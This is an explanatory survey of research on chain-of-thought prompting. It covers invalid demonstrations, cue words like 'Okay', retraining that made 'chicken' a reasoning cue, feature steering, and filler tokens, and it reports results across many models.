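When Greek letters replaced the numbers in the GSM8K demonstrations, in both the questions and the rationales, the demonstrations contained no arithmetic but still recovered 90% of the gain. With decimals such as 5.5 instead of whole numbers, accuracy was slightly higher than with the originals. On a task of sorting single digits, demonstrations with two-digit numbers raised accuracy from 60.6% to 80.0%. Clearly, the symbols don't need to resemble those in the test questions, provided that they play the same role. However, deleting the symbols eliminated the gain.

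Two results from the sports task show that a rationale's relevance to its question matters. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh invented a player, Adair Foster, and an activity, juggling paper cups, and wrote rationales that treat both as part of basketball. Accuracy was 79.7% when the demonstration questions also mentioned the invented player and activity, but 69.2%, a little worse than direct answering, when the questions kept the real names.

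Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh also put the rationales into the word order of Yoda, the *Star Wars* character, to test whether it matters how common a kind of text is on the web. GSM8K accuracy dropped by 4 points. On a task about calendar dates, it dropped from 45.2% to 30.8%, just under the score for direct answering. This somewhat supports the idea that demonstrations work better when they resemble training text, but the new word order also separated words that belong together, so rarity may not be the cause. They then varied how random the wording of the rationales was, and accuracy fell as the randomness increased. This is evidence against the random-token hypothesis for this generation of models.

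### Harder tasks

Critics of the early studies objected that they covered only a few tasks, most of them fairly easy. In response, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, tested on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which earlier language models had not beaten the average human rater. They wrote illogical rationales that led to correct answers, such as "If tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018." Averaged over all tasks, OpenAI's Codex did best with valid rationales, almost as well with invalid ones, and worst with direct answering, though the order varied by task.

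While writing the invalid prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the standard prompts for at least three of the tasks already contained mistakes. In one prompt, −41 became −61 halfway through a calculation, but the final product was still correct. The people who wrote those prompts confirmed the errors. Some of the published gains from chain-of-thought therefore came from partly invalid demonstrations.

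The experiment is a weaker test of invalid reasoning than the paper's title suggests. It used one model, with three demonstrations per task. The invalid rationale for a task about logical expressions opens with "Let's think step by step" and states the correct rules for brackets and the order of operations, then makes the nonsensical claim that English doesn't permit multiple negatives. A model could get a cue to reason step by step and most of the method from such a prompt, and use them better than they are used in the demonstration.

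*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) tested GPT-4 on shift ciphers, a task in which the researchers could control almost everything. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so with a shift of 13 "stay" becomes "fgnl". The prompt described the cipher and decoded "fgnl" letter by letter, and GPT-4 then had to decode a new seven-letter word in the same way. It averaged 32% with these worked steps, but scored zero for most shift sizes without them.

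To test whether the steps had to be correct, the researchers replaced the decoded letters s, t, a and y with random ones, so the steps spelled "wabi" but the demonstration still ended with "stay". In another version, the text described a shift of 13 while the example used 14. GPT-4's accuracy stayed about the same in both cases. But the prompt still explained the cipher in words and asked the model to work one letter at a time, so GPT-4 did not depend on the example for instructions.

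Prabhakar and colleagues then told GPT-4 to go through the same steps but write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter, and they changed the demonstration to match. Accuracy fell to roughly the level of the prompt without steps, and telling the model to think of each letter silently before writing the asterisk made no difference. GPT-4 had to write letters in its own output to benefit from the steps, even though the letters in the demonstration didn't have to be correct.

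Those letters didn't all have to be correct either. With a shift of 13 and common words, GPT-4 gave the right answer in 70 cases out of 100, but it had decoded every letter correctly in only 15 of those. It often needed only a few correct letters to produce a familiar word. When the answers were nonsense strings, it was right in only 26 cases.

### Demonstrations from a different task

Irrelevant demonstrations don't always ruin a model's arithmetic. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested models with up to 27 billion parameters on GSM8K, using worked examples from unrelated tasks, such as questions about sports or coin flips. The models still did arithmetic about the question they were given. With some of these prompts, they were almost as accurate as with proper maths demonstrations and clearly more accurate than with "Let's think step by step".

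This result is compatible with the one about Leah and Patricia. A sports demonstration is irrelevant to the test problem, but its reasoning fits its own question. The prompt about Leah instead follows each question with reasoning about something else. A model that copies the sports demonstrations will write reasoning that fits the question it was given, while a model that copies the Leah prompt won't. The match between question and reasoning within each demonstration therefore seems to matter more than any resemblance between the demonstration and the test problem. This would also explain why accuracy halved when other researchers swapped intact rationales between demonstrations.

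Yang and colleagues also found that models used more connecting words, such as "so" and "then", and fewer verbs when given any kind of worked demonstration than when given the step-by-step phrase alone. The models seem to have learned a compact style of reasoning from the examples and the mathematics from their training. The evidence for this is mostly correlational. Accuracy rose with the number of verbs up to a point and then fell, but difficult questions may both require more verbs and cause more mistakes.

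The tolerance for errors also has a limit. Yang and colleagues found that with four or five demonstrations, wrong answers or rationales made little difference, as in the earlier studies. With 40, accuracy fell by about half on a task about dates and on GSM8K, where the wrong rationales swapped plus with minus and multiplication with division. On the coin-flip task, which has only two possible answers, an 8-billion-parameter model began to give the opposite of the correct answer when all the demonstrations did so.

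A few bad demonstrations evidently don't override the habits a model learned in training, but a long series of them can. Most of the findings that make demonstrations look unimportant come from prompts with one to eight demonstrations.

### Do newer models still need demonstrations?

After correcting the scoring problem that had made worked examples look more useful than they were, Cheng and colleagues found that the examples still substantially helped some older or very small models: Llama 2 7B, the first Qwen 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. Slightly stronger models, such as Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, did best with only an instruction to reason step by step. Worked examples generally did not help larger recent models, whichever of several methods the researchers used to select the examples.

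They wondered whether the usual demonstrations were too simple, so they replaced them with solutions written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max. These worked better than the usual demonstrations, but only occasionally better than no demonstrations. For example, Qwen2.5 72B did better on competition mathematics with six solutions by Qwen2.5-Max than with no demonstrations.

Demonstrations can change a model's answers without making it more accurate overall. Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore demonstrations, and as evidence they show that Qwen2.5 7B's attention to them is low when it writes its answer. But in their GSM8K results, Llama 3.1 8B made 183 mistakes without demonstrations and 182 with eight of them, and it missed only 91 questions both times. The demonstrations therefore changed the outcome on 183 questions, 92 for the better and 91 for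 the worse.

Demonstrations can also change how long a model reasons. Yang and colleagues compared short handwritten rationales with long ones produced by reasoning models. With the short ones, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 26.8% on GSM8K and wrote 92 tokens per answer. With long ones from a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, Llama scored 46.2% and wrote 343 tokens. The instruction-trained version of Llama scored 77.0% with the short rationales, 82.5% with one set of long ones, and 62.0% with another, longer set. The comparison included no prompt without demonstrations, so the long rationales may have raised scores or the short ones may have lowered them.

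Worked examples can make reasoning models less accurate. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested five such models on the 2025 edition of AIME and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For each test question, they retrieved the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000 with high-quality solutions in the style of DeepSeek-R1, and used them as demonstrations. All five models did worse with these demonstrations than with none. On AIME, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by as much as 35%. On GPQA, three examples lowered it by 4 to 8%. Accuracy fell even for two models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions during training and so were already familiar with the style.

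Wang and colleagues describe two ways this goes wrong. Sometimes the model treats a similar problem as the same one. In one case, the example and the test question both involved the digits 1 to 8. The example split them into two groups with sums of around 18, and the model copied that step into a divisibility problem where it didn't apply. In other cases, the model fails to carry over a method that would have helped. One example listed all the forbidden pairs of neighbours, and the test question called for a similar list of forbidden triples of chairs. The model made no list and forbade all pairs.

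The models then compared the two problems in writing, worked out which strategies carried over, and solved the new problem without seeing the example's solution. They did better this way than with no demonstrations. A version of the method with an added round of self-correction raised the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output by 12.0 points on AIME and 4.8 on GPQA. The content of the examples was therefore useful, but the models used it poorly when it was placed directly in the prompt.

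### Evidence that reasoning models do learn from demonstrations

Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, report what looks like the opposite result. They gave models up to 128 worked demonstrations, far more than the other studies discussed here. As they added demonstrations, models without reasoning training behaved erratically on mathematics, and Llama 3.3 70B sometimes got worse. Reasoning models improved steadily. Qwen3 14B's accuracy on geometry problems rose from 66.2% with 16 demonstrations to 73.1% with 128, while the reasoning it wrote before its answer became 24% shorter.

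When Chung and colleagues switched off that written reasoning and kept all 128 demonstrations, the same model scored 65.8%. The model therefore had to reason in writing to get the full benefit of the demonstrations. On questions about detective stories, though, Qwen3 14B scored 72.7% with or without written reasoning.

The choice of examples probably accounts for part of the disagreement with Wang and colleagues, who selected examples for their similarity to the test question. Chung and colleagues compared examples chosen this way with the least similar ones. Similar examples were better for sorting customers' banking queries into categories. For mathematics and detective stories, they were worse than dissimilar or unselected ones, averaged over five models. Two problems can look alike but need different methods, in which case the worked solution misleads the model. Wang and colleagues also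 used harder problems and at most a few examples, with very long solutions.

The order of the demonstrations also mattered, and it mattered more as their number grew, whereas in classification it had little effect. An ordering that moves gradually from one idea to the next improved geometry accuracy by up to 5.4 points with 64 demonstrations. If demonstrations only set the format of the answer or prompted the model to reason, any order should work equally well. Chung and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learn procedures from the prompt. Still, a rise in accuracy between 16 and 128 demonstrations doesn't establish that 128 are better than none, because a few demonstrations could lower accuracy and more could restore it.

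### When matching real demonstrations is a low bar

The effect of demonstrations depends on what a model can already do. In text-davinci-002 and Llama 2 7B, they elicit written reasoning and improve it. Models like Qwen2.5 already reason well when told to, so demonstrations mostly set the answer's format. In reasoning models, a few long demonstrations can hurt performance, but a large, well-ordered set may teach them something about the procedure.

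A random-token prompt that matches real demonstrations would therefore mean something different in each case. With text-davinci-002, it would have to recover a 33-point gap over direct answering, and a cue alone could not recover the last 8 points. With Qwen2.5, it would have nothing to recover beyond what the instruction already provides. With a reasoning model, the comparison can make random tokens look helpful even when they lower accuracy. Suppose a model scores 50% with no demonstrations, 40% with a misleading worked example and 48% with random tokens. The random tokens would beat the chain-of-thought demonstration by 8 points, although they lowered the model's accuracy by 2.

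A fair test on a recent model needs a setting where the content of demonstrations is known to help, such as the geometry experiment. A researcher could give Qwen3 14B 16 real demonstrations and replace the other 112 with random tokens of the same length. If accuracy still rose from 66% to about 73%, length or noise would be enough to explain the gain. If it stayed at 66%, the model must have been using the content of the extra demonstrations.

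## Why would a prompt without reasoning make a model reason better?

Demonstrations with wrong sums, or a single sentence about thinking step by step, can get a model to write out a sound solution. A common explanation is that the model learned to write solutions during training, and the prompt only makes it more likely to do so. If so, anything the model associates with writing solutions should work equally well, whether or not it makes sense to a person. Random tokens would work too if the model had learned this association for them.

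### The prompt as evidence about the task

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods*, give this view a mathematical form. They assume that a hidden task lies behind every training document, such as naming colours or doing arithmetic. A model that had learned from such documents perfectly would answer a new question by averaging over all the tasks it might be facing:

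P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | question, task) × P(task | prompt)

The first factor is how likely the answer is if the model is doing a particular task. The second is the weight that the task gets, given everything in the prompt. By Bayes' rule, that weight depends on how common the task is in training and how often it comes with text like the prompt:

P(task | prompt) ∝ P(task) × P(prompt | task)

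Nothing here requires the prompt to contain an argument. It only has to be more typical of one task than of the others.

Suppose a model can respond to a word problem in two ways. It can answer at once, which gives the right answer 20% of the time, or write a worked solution, which gives the right answer 80% of the time. In its training data, 90% of responses to such problems were quick answers, so by default its accuracy is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%. Now suppose that half of all worked solutions in the data began with "Okay", but only one quick answer in 200 did. Because "Okay" is 100 times as common at the start of worked solutions, starting the response with it raises the odds of a worked solution from 1:9 to 100:9, a probability of 92%. Accuracy rises to 75%, although "Okay" contains no information about the problem.

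Random tokens follow the same arithmetic. The last two rows below treat each of 50 tokens as a separate piece of evidence.

| Text added to the prompt | Likelihood in worked solutions relative to quick answers | Weight on worked solutions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10% | 26% |
| "Okay" | 100 | 92% | 75% |
| Random tokens, equally common in both | 1 | 10% | 26% |
| 50 random tokens, each 1.1 times as common in worked solutions | 117 | 93% | 76% |
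| 50 random tokens, each 0.9 times as common in worked solutions | 0.005 | under 0.1% | 20% |

Random tokens could also work as a cue, but only if they came from text that the model associates with worked solutions. Tokens from GSM8K solutions are better candidates than tokens from general text, which could shift the weights in either direction or not at all.

This is probably harder than the example suggests. Real models also learn the order in which tokens occur, and a jumble of digits and equals signs is very unlikely in a worked solution. A model might treat it as a third kind of text, such as a corrupted file, and continue with more of the same. Hu and colleagues' proof also applies only to prompts that could have occurred in the training data.

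Their analysis predicts that each demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of the right task, so the error from choosing the wrong task shrinks exponentially as demonstrations are added. The same multiplication would explain why 40 wrong demonstrations did much more harm than four or five.

The account also explains how true statements can lower a model's accuracy. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten demonstrations of an invented kind of arithmetic in which each city stands for its longitude, so that Paris + Beijing = 2 + 116 = 118. GPT-4 got 59.5% of new problems right when the demonstrations gave only answers, and 81.5% when they included full reasoning. Its accuracy fell to 2.5% when the reasoning consisted of true but irrelevant facts about the cities' populations, which were evidence for a different task. Adding back some of the useful steps raised accuracy to 66% in one version and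 80% in another.

The formula only approximates how real models behave. If the demonstrations are independent examples of one task, a Bayesian model should give the same answer whatever order they come in. Hu and colleagues discuss an objection by Falck and colleagues (2024), who found that GPT-3.5 violates a condition that any such model must meet. They reply that commercial models may not have learned from the kind of data the theory assumes. The theorem could then still be correct, but the reply doesn't show how well it describes the models people use. The effect of order in the experiments with 128 demonstrations also supports the objection.

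### An early test: changing only the first token

If the behaviour is already in the model, a special prompt should not be needed to bring it out. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, brought it out without one in models that are now several generations old. They gave PaLM-2 Large only a question, took the ten most probable first tokens of its reply instead of just the top one, and let the model continue as usual from each.

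One question was about the total price of 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of that price. The most probable reply was just "$60.00", which is wrong. The reply that began with the tenth most probable token included the calculation and the correct answer, $64.

Wang and Zhou chose among the ten replies without knowing the correct answer by measuring the model's confidence in each final answer. For each token of the answer, they subtracted the probability of the second most likely token from that of the most likely one, then averaged the results. The wrong answer, $60, scored 0.029, and the $64 reached through written reasoning scored 0.994. Across the first 100 GSM8K questions, the highest-scoring of the ten replies contained written reasoning 88% of the time.

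Changing the first token raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy on GSM8K from 34.8% to 63.2%, compared with 75.1% for the step-by-step sentence. That is 70% of the gain from the sentence, but it required generating ten replies. A majority vote over ten ordinary samples reached only 40.6%, because nearly all of them started with a direct answer.

A prompt can only select a procedure that the model already has, and selection did not explain everything. When a problem took three or more steps, good solutions became rare among the ten replies. On some artificial puzzles, such as working out who is lying from a chain of statements, the models did better when they copied a procedure from worked demonstrations that showed how to keep track of each person in turn. Wang and Zhou describe these demonstrations as "teaching" the model.

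### The effect of "Okay"

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* takes the idea much further, mainly using Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose training data is public. The researchers fixed the first two tokens of its reply, a full stop with a blank line and then "Okay", and let the model write the rest. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%. A version trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, scored 75% without the cue.

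The prompt already told the model to solve the problem step by step, but that instruction alone left much of its ability unused. In one problem, 834 students make up two-thirds of a school. When the reply had to start with "Answer", the model gave the wrong total, 1002, and stopped. When it had to start with "Okay", the model wrote 335 tokens and reached the correct total, 1251.

The researchers chose this cue using training problems and no correct answers, whereas the best of 160 random strings was picked by its score on the test questions. They took the 20 openings the model was most likely to write anyway, generated 16 replies with each one to each of 30 training problems, and kept the opening whose replies agreed with each other most often. The same method picked "Alright," for Qwen3-14B, whose score rose from 72% to 87%.

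They also tried random tokens. This is one of the more direct tests of the random-token idea, although the tokens were placed at the start of the reply, not in demonstrations. Five random pairs of tokens gave accuracies between 27% and 42%, no better than leaving the opening free. A blank line alone gave 77%, because the model nearly always continued it with "Okay". When a random token followed the blank line, taking the place of "Okay", accuracy fell to between 33% and 47%.

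Olmo-3-7B scored 38.8% with four worked demonstrations and 67.5% when "Okay" was added after them, so the demonstrations alone were not enough to bring out the behaviour either. Perhaps the model imitated their short textbook style, and adding "Okay" made it write in a longer style with more checking.

### Is the gain just a matter of length?

The cue makes replies longer, from an average of 4,800 tokens to 6,700, so the model might simply benefit from more computation. Different openings help to separate the two:

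| Opening of the reply | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | Median length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Left free | 41.5 | 740 |
| "Okay" | 76.9 | 1,488 |
| "To" | 56.7 | 368 |
| "Problem" | 6.3 | 722 |
| "Answer" | 17.2 | 5 |

Starting replies with "To" made them half as long as usual and more accurate. Starting with "Problem" left the length about the same but greatly reduced accuracy, because the model restated the question and listed steps without carrying them out. Some other openings produced twice as much text as "Okay" but were less accurate than letting the model choose its own opening.

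The researchers also cut off all replies at the same length and marked an answer as correct only if it came before the cut. Replies that began with "Okay" were more accurate at every limit from 1,000 tokens up. Without the cue, the model needed a majority vote over nine replies, with 6.7 times as many tokens, to match a single reply that began with "Okay". Length may explain some of the gain, but it can't explain most of it.

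The cue seems mostly to bring out an ability the model already has. Olmo-3-7B solved 94.0% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts without the cue and 95.4% with it. The cue made correct solutions much more frequent but added few problems that the model could not otherwise solve. This was less true of harder problems, such as those in AIME24, where the share that Qwen3-14B solved at least once rose from 38% to 62%.

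The other result comes from swapping openings between the original model and the version trained with reinforcement learning. The original model scored 77.7% when it continued the trained model's openings, slightly more than the 75.1% the trained model scored on its own. The trained model scored only 43.7% when it continued the original model's openings, so on this test reinforcement learning had mostly taught the model how to begin its answers.

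### Turning "chicken" into a cue

Mid-training is a late stage in which a model learns from a smaller, selected set of text. In Olmo-3-7B's mid-training data, 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces (long worked solutions written by other models) begin with "Okay". This is only a correlation, so the researchers edited the data and trained the model again.

They started from the same partly trained model each time and used 10 billion tokens of the mid-training data, in the same order. In one version they replaced every "okay" with "chicken". In another they made the same replacement and also changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," in a large collection of short questions and answers. The scores are for MATH-500 and are lower than before because the training was shorter.

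| Opening of the reply | Original data | "Okay" becomes "chicken" | "Okay" also introduces questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left free | 13.8 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| "Okay" | 31.9 | 38.3 | 0.2 |
| "Chicken" | 2.4 | 37.2 | 40.1 |
| "Hmm" | 30.4 | 37.5 | 40.2 |

With the original data, a model that had to begin its reply with "Chicken" generated a new problem about chicken nuggets. After the edit, it wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem. In other contexts, it still used the word to mean a bird or a food. When the researchers repeated the edit on the full 100 billion tokens of mid-training data, replies starting with "Chicken" scored 76.9%, as good as those starting with "Okay" in the normal model.

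The last column shows the reverse. When the only change to the training data was that "Okay" now introduced questions, a model that began its response with "Okay" wrote an unrelated question and answered that, so its accuracy fell almost to zero.

Frequency in the mid-training data doesn't explain all of this. "Okay" kept its effect after the first edit removed it from that data, probably because the model had already learned the association in earlier training. "Hmm" opens only 13 of about 149,000 traces, yet it worked nearly as well as "Okay". Before mid-training, the model already tended to continue "Hmm" with "I'm not sure what", so its ordinary use as a sign of hesitation may have helped. Accuracy with a free opening also rose after both edits, and the researchers could not establish why.

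A smaller model, SmolLM3-3B, showed the same pattern, and its associations depended on what came before the word. After the second edit, the model scored 2.4% with "Okay" after a blank line and 25.0% with "Okay" after the tag that opens a reasoning block, where the edited data did not associate the word with questions.

The researchers did something similar with an instruction. They replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the 10 billion tokens, then told the model to "Think duck duck goose" without fixing any part of its reply.

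| Instruction | MATH-500, original data | MATH-500, edited data | GSM8K, original data | GSM8K, edited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Think step by step" | 12.2 | 14.9 | 9.5 | 16.0 |
| "Think duck duck goose" | 6.4 | 16.5 | 4.2 | 18.8 |

The nonsense phrase, "duck duck goose", became as effective as the sensible one, "step by step". But all these scores are low, and the sensible phrase improved too, so part of the rise probably didn't come from the new association. On MATH-500, "duck duck goose" gained 10.1 points and "step by step" gained 2.7, which leaves about 7 points for the association.

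These experiments support the selection view more directly than any experiment with prompts alone, because the researchers changed the association and the behaviour changed with it. They are also evidence against the idea that random tokens generally improve reasoning. Before the edit, "Chicken" was worse than no cue at all, and it became useful only after thousands of documents had used it to introduce reasoning.

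### Cues differ between models

*Mid-Think* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in Qwen3-8B, a model whose reasoning users can switch on or off. The model normally puts its reasoning between special tags. With the tags removed and "Okay" at the start of the reply, it scored 94.1% on MATH-500, compared with 94.6% in its normal reasoning mode and 83.2% with reasoning off. On AIME, it scored 72.7% with "Okay" and no tags, 71.6% in its normal reasoning mode and 21.3% with reasoning off.

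Yang and colleagues then tested "We" as a cue within a prompt that also contained the signal for no reasoning. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 82.2% with "We", about the same as with reasoning switched off, and 92.3% with "Okay". In DASD-4B-Thinking, whose training traces begin with "We need", "We" raised accuracy from 82.4% to 88.8%. So a cue seems to work when it matches the traces a model learned from, though these are different models and neither was retrained to test this.

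Some models have no such cue, or don't need one. None of the openings the Olmo researchers tried raised Llama 3.1 8B above 2% on MATH-500. Four worked demonstrations raised its score to 18.7%, no doubt partly by showing it how to format an answer. Without them, the software could find no answer in 94% of its replies. Adding a cue to the demonstrations lowered its score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote out solutions, and scored 63.3% without a cue and 60.0% with "Okay". Among models with full instruction or reasoning training, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct gained 1.6 points from a cue and Olmo-3-7B-Think gained nothing.

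### Starting the reasoning from inside the model

In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) changed the model's internal activations without changing the prompt. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent those activations as a combination of a few active features from a large set. This let them strengthen one feature and add the resulting change to the model's activations, a procedure known as steering.

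To find the right features, the researchers gave each model 1,000 GSM8K training questions, both with an instruction to answer directly and with a CoT instruction. They looked for features whose activity at the first step of the reply differed most between the two instructions, and kept those that improved accuracy when strengthened. In the tests, they told the model to give only the answer and steered it only while it produced its first token. They changed one feature in the Llama models, five in the Qwen models and ten in the Gemma models.

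| Model | Direct (%) | Direct with steering (%) | CoT (%) | Recovered share (%) | Average tokens written (direct / steered / CoT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 24.5 | 73.3 | 79.3 | 89 | 17 / 83 / 234 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 46.7 | 88.8 | 96.1 | 85 | 12 / 53 / 268 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9 | 60.6 | 59.7 | 102 | 14 / 357 / 400 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5 | 60.0 | 61.1 | 96 | 32 / 141 / 421 |
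| Gemma 3 4B | 8.4 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 94 | 6 / 243 / 193 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.2 | 70.9 | 92.7 | 71 | 5 / 101 / 181 |

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of steering over CoT in the Qwen models. On GPQA, their CoT replies averaged 508 and 510 tokens with very little spread, which suggests a limit of about 512 tokens. The same limit may have cut off some of their CoT solutions on GSM8K before they reached an answer. This is less likely for Llama and Gemma, whose GSM8K replies were much shorter.

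Steering appears to work much like a cue. Without it, Llama 3.1 8B was most likely to begin its GSM8K replies with "$" or a number such as "16". With it, the most likely first token was "Let", as in the start of an explanation. Steering this one feature even slightly later in the reply had little effect.

To test whether the feature only tracks the look of step-by-step text, He and colleagues used a pseudo-CoT prompt as a control. It told the model to restate the problem with words like "First" and "Therefore" but not to calculate anything before answering. The feature was even less active than with the direct prompt, whereas several differently worded requests to think or explain activated it strongly. This is evidence against the feature simply responding to formatting. But the control measured only the feature's activity, not accuracy, and the explicit ban on calculating could itself have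 suppressed that activity.

It is also unclear whether CoT prompts normally work through this feature. On 200 GSM8K questions, the feature was more active with CoT than with direct answering, but the correlation was only 0.14. Its activity was unrelated to whether the answer was correct. Strengthening the feature is one way to start the reasoning, but ordinary prompts may start it in other ways.

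He and colleagues tested this more directly by removing the effect of 25 such features from Qwen3-4B while it answered with CoT. Accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1% on GSM8K and from 98.8% to 62.8% on a logic task. The GSM8K replies grew from 421 to 479 tokens, so some may have hit the limit before giving an answer. That explanation is less likely for the logic task, where replies became somewhat shorter. The features seem to matter for good reasoning, although removing 25 of them could also damage other things the model needs.

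### The model still writes out its reasoning

In all the successful cases, the trigger led to written reasoning as well as a better answer. The replies that Wang and Zhou selected usually contained a worked solution. Olmo-3-7B wrote thousands of tokens after "Okay", and 97% of those replies contained a phrase about checking the work. After "Okay", Qwen3-8B wrote "wait" about as often as in its normal reasoning mode. The steered models in the study by He and colleagues also wrote their steps, though the larger Llama model needed only a fifth as many tokens as with CoT. In the city experiment, the demonstrations with full reasoning showed GPT-4 the steps to write before its answer. These studies show that other triggers can replace the words of the prompt, but not that a model can do without its own written reasoning.

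The closest result to an exception comes from a cruder form of steering that He and colleagues used for comparison. They added the average difference in activations between CoT and direct prompts, without separating it into features. On the logic task, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 50.8% to 56.0%, while the model still wrote only about three tokens. The gain could come from latent reasoning, but it is small enough to be chance, and CoT reached 77.2%.

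An experiment in *Mid-Think* separates the trigger from the text that follows it. Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-14B write its full reasoning on MATH-500, kept only the first 10% to 60% of it, and made the model answer from that part. The usual opening was always included, but accuracy rose steadily with the amount of reasoning they kept, so the model also needed the text after the opening.

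## Can meaningless tokens before the answer replace written reasoning?

In the successful experiments with odd prompts and cues, the model still wrote out its solution. In experiments with filler tokens, the model reads the question, then a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, and has to answer immediately without writing any steps. If the filler raises its accuracy, the improvement can't come from written reasoning.

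### What the extra tokens add

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers (about 60 in DeepSeek V3). At every layer, the model can combine what it has computed for one token with what it has computed for all earlier tokens. A hundred dots after the question give the model a hundred more positions at which to process the question. It can use the results from all of them at the last position, where it produces the answer.

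*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (Jang, Yang and Augenstein, 2025) describes how much attention filler tokens add. In a prompt of T tokens, each token attends to itself and to every token before it, which makes T(T + 1) ÷ 2 pairs. Adding M filler tokens raises the total to (T + M)(T + M + 1) ÷ 2. For a 100-token prompt, 300 filler tokens increase the number of pairs from 5,050 to 80,200, or nearly 16 times as many.

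All this extra work happens in parallel, and the number of layers stays the same. Suppose a model has to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. It can look up 74 and 6 at the same time, at different positions, but it can only add them in a later layer, once it has both. A long chain of such dependent steps can need more layers than the model has. Written reasoning avoids this problem. When a model writes "74", that token goes back in at the first layer, so the next step can use every layer again. A filler dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so it carries no result back to the first layer. This formally limits which problems filler can help with.

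### No gain in 2023

Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They replaced its chain of thought with ellipses and varied the number of ellipses, up to the length of the longest of 100 rationales the model had written for the same question. Accuracy did not rise on any test and fell slightly on some.

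Only one of the eight tests provides much evidence about whether ellipses can replace written reasoning, because ordinary CoT added less than 5 points on six of the others and lowered accuracy on the last. The exception is AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, where CoT raised the model's accuracy from 28% to 43% and the ellipses recovered none of that gain.

### Training a small model to use dots

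The failure could have been due to the design of transformers or to what these particular models had learned. Jacob Pfau and colleagues tested this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* by training a tiny four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters on two artificial puzzles.

In the 3SUM puzzle, the model gets a list of numbers and has to determine whether any three of them have digits that add up to a multiple of 10 in every column. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three numbers do, because their first digits add up to 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and their second digits to 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. A list of 12 numbers contains 220 triples.

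The puzzle suits filler tokens because the model can check each pair of numbers independently, adding the two and looking for a third number that cancels the sum. Each dot can therefore handle a different pair. On lists of 12 three-digit numbers, the model reached 100% accuracy with dots. Without dots it reached 66%, close to guessing on this data, even after five times as many passes through the training examples. On lists of six numbers, it learned the puzzle with or without dots.

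In the other puzzle, 2SUM-Transform, the model counts how many pairs of numbers cancel out, but it sees the numbers only after every digit has been shifted. The last item of the input shows which of ten possible shifts was used, so the model can't start counting pairs while it reads the numbers. The filler was a copy of the shifted numbers with dots in between. In the best of five runs, accuracy was 78.7% with no intermediate tokens, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% when the model wrote out the unshifted numbers.

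The model needed very specific training to use the dots. For 3SUM, half of its training examples contained dots, and half contained a chain of thought that listed the pair sums in a fixed order. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, with lists of 14 numbers, accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. They also tried a chain of thought closer to human reasoning, in which each step depended on the previous result. In eight of nine runs, the model did not learn to use the dots, and in the ninth it hardly needed them.

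In most ordinary worked solutions, later steps depend on earlier ones. Pfau and colleagues therefore thought that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler tokens, though they expected models to learn to use them if the training text contained enough reasoning that could be done in parallel.

### Gains without special training

Larger models acquired the ability without being trained specifically for it. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (December 2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested models on two sets of mathematics problems. One set has 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from an American middle-school contest. The other has computer-generated expressions with five to seven operations, such as (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)), where // means division rounded down.

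Each prompt had ten solved examples and an instruction to give only a number. Greenblatt used counting as filler, up to 300 for the competition problems and up to 100 for the expressions. In a separate condition, the prompt had no filler but stated the problem 5 or 10 times.

| Accuracy (%) | Competition: plain | Counting | Repeated | Expressions: plain | Counting | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
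| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 43.2 | 56.8 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6 | 32.7 | 35.8 | 16.2 | 15.0 | 15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2 | 30.4 | 29.8 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
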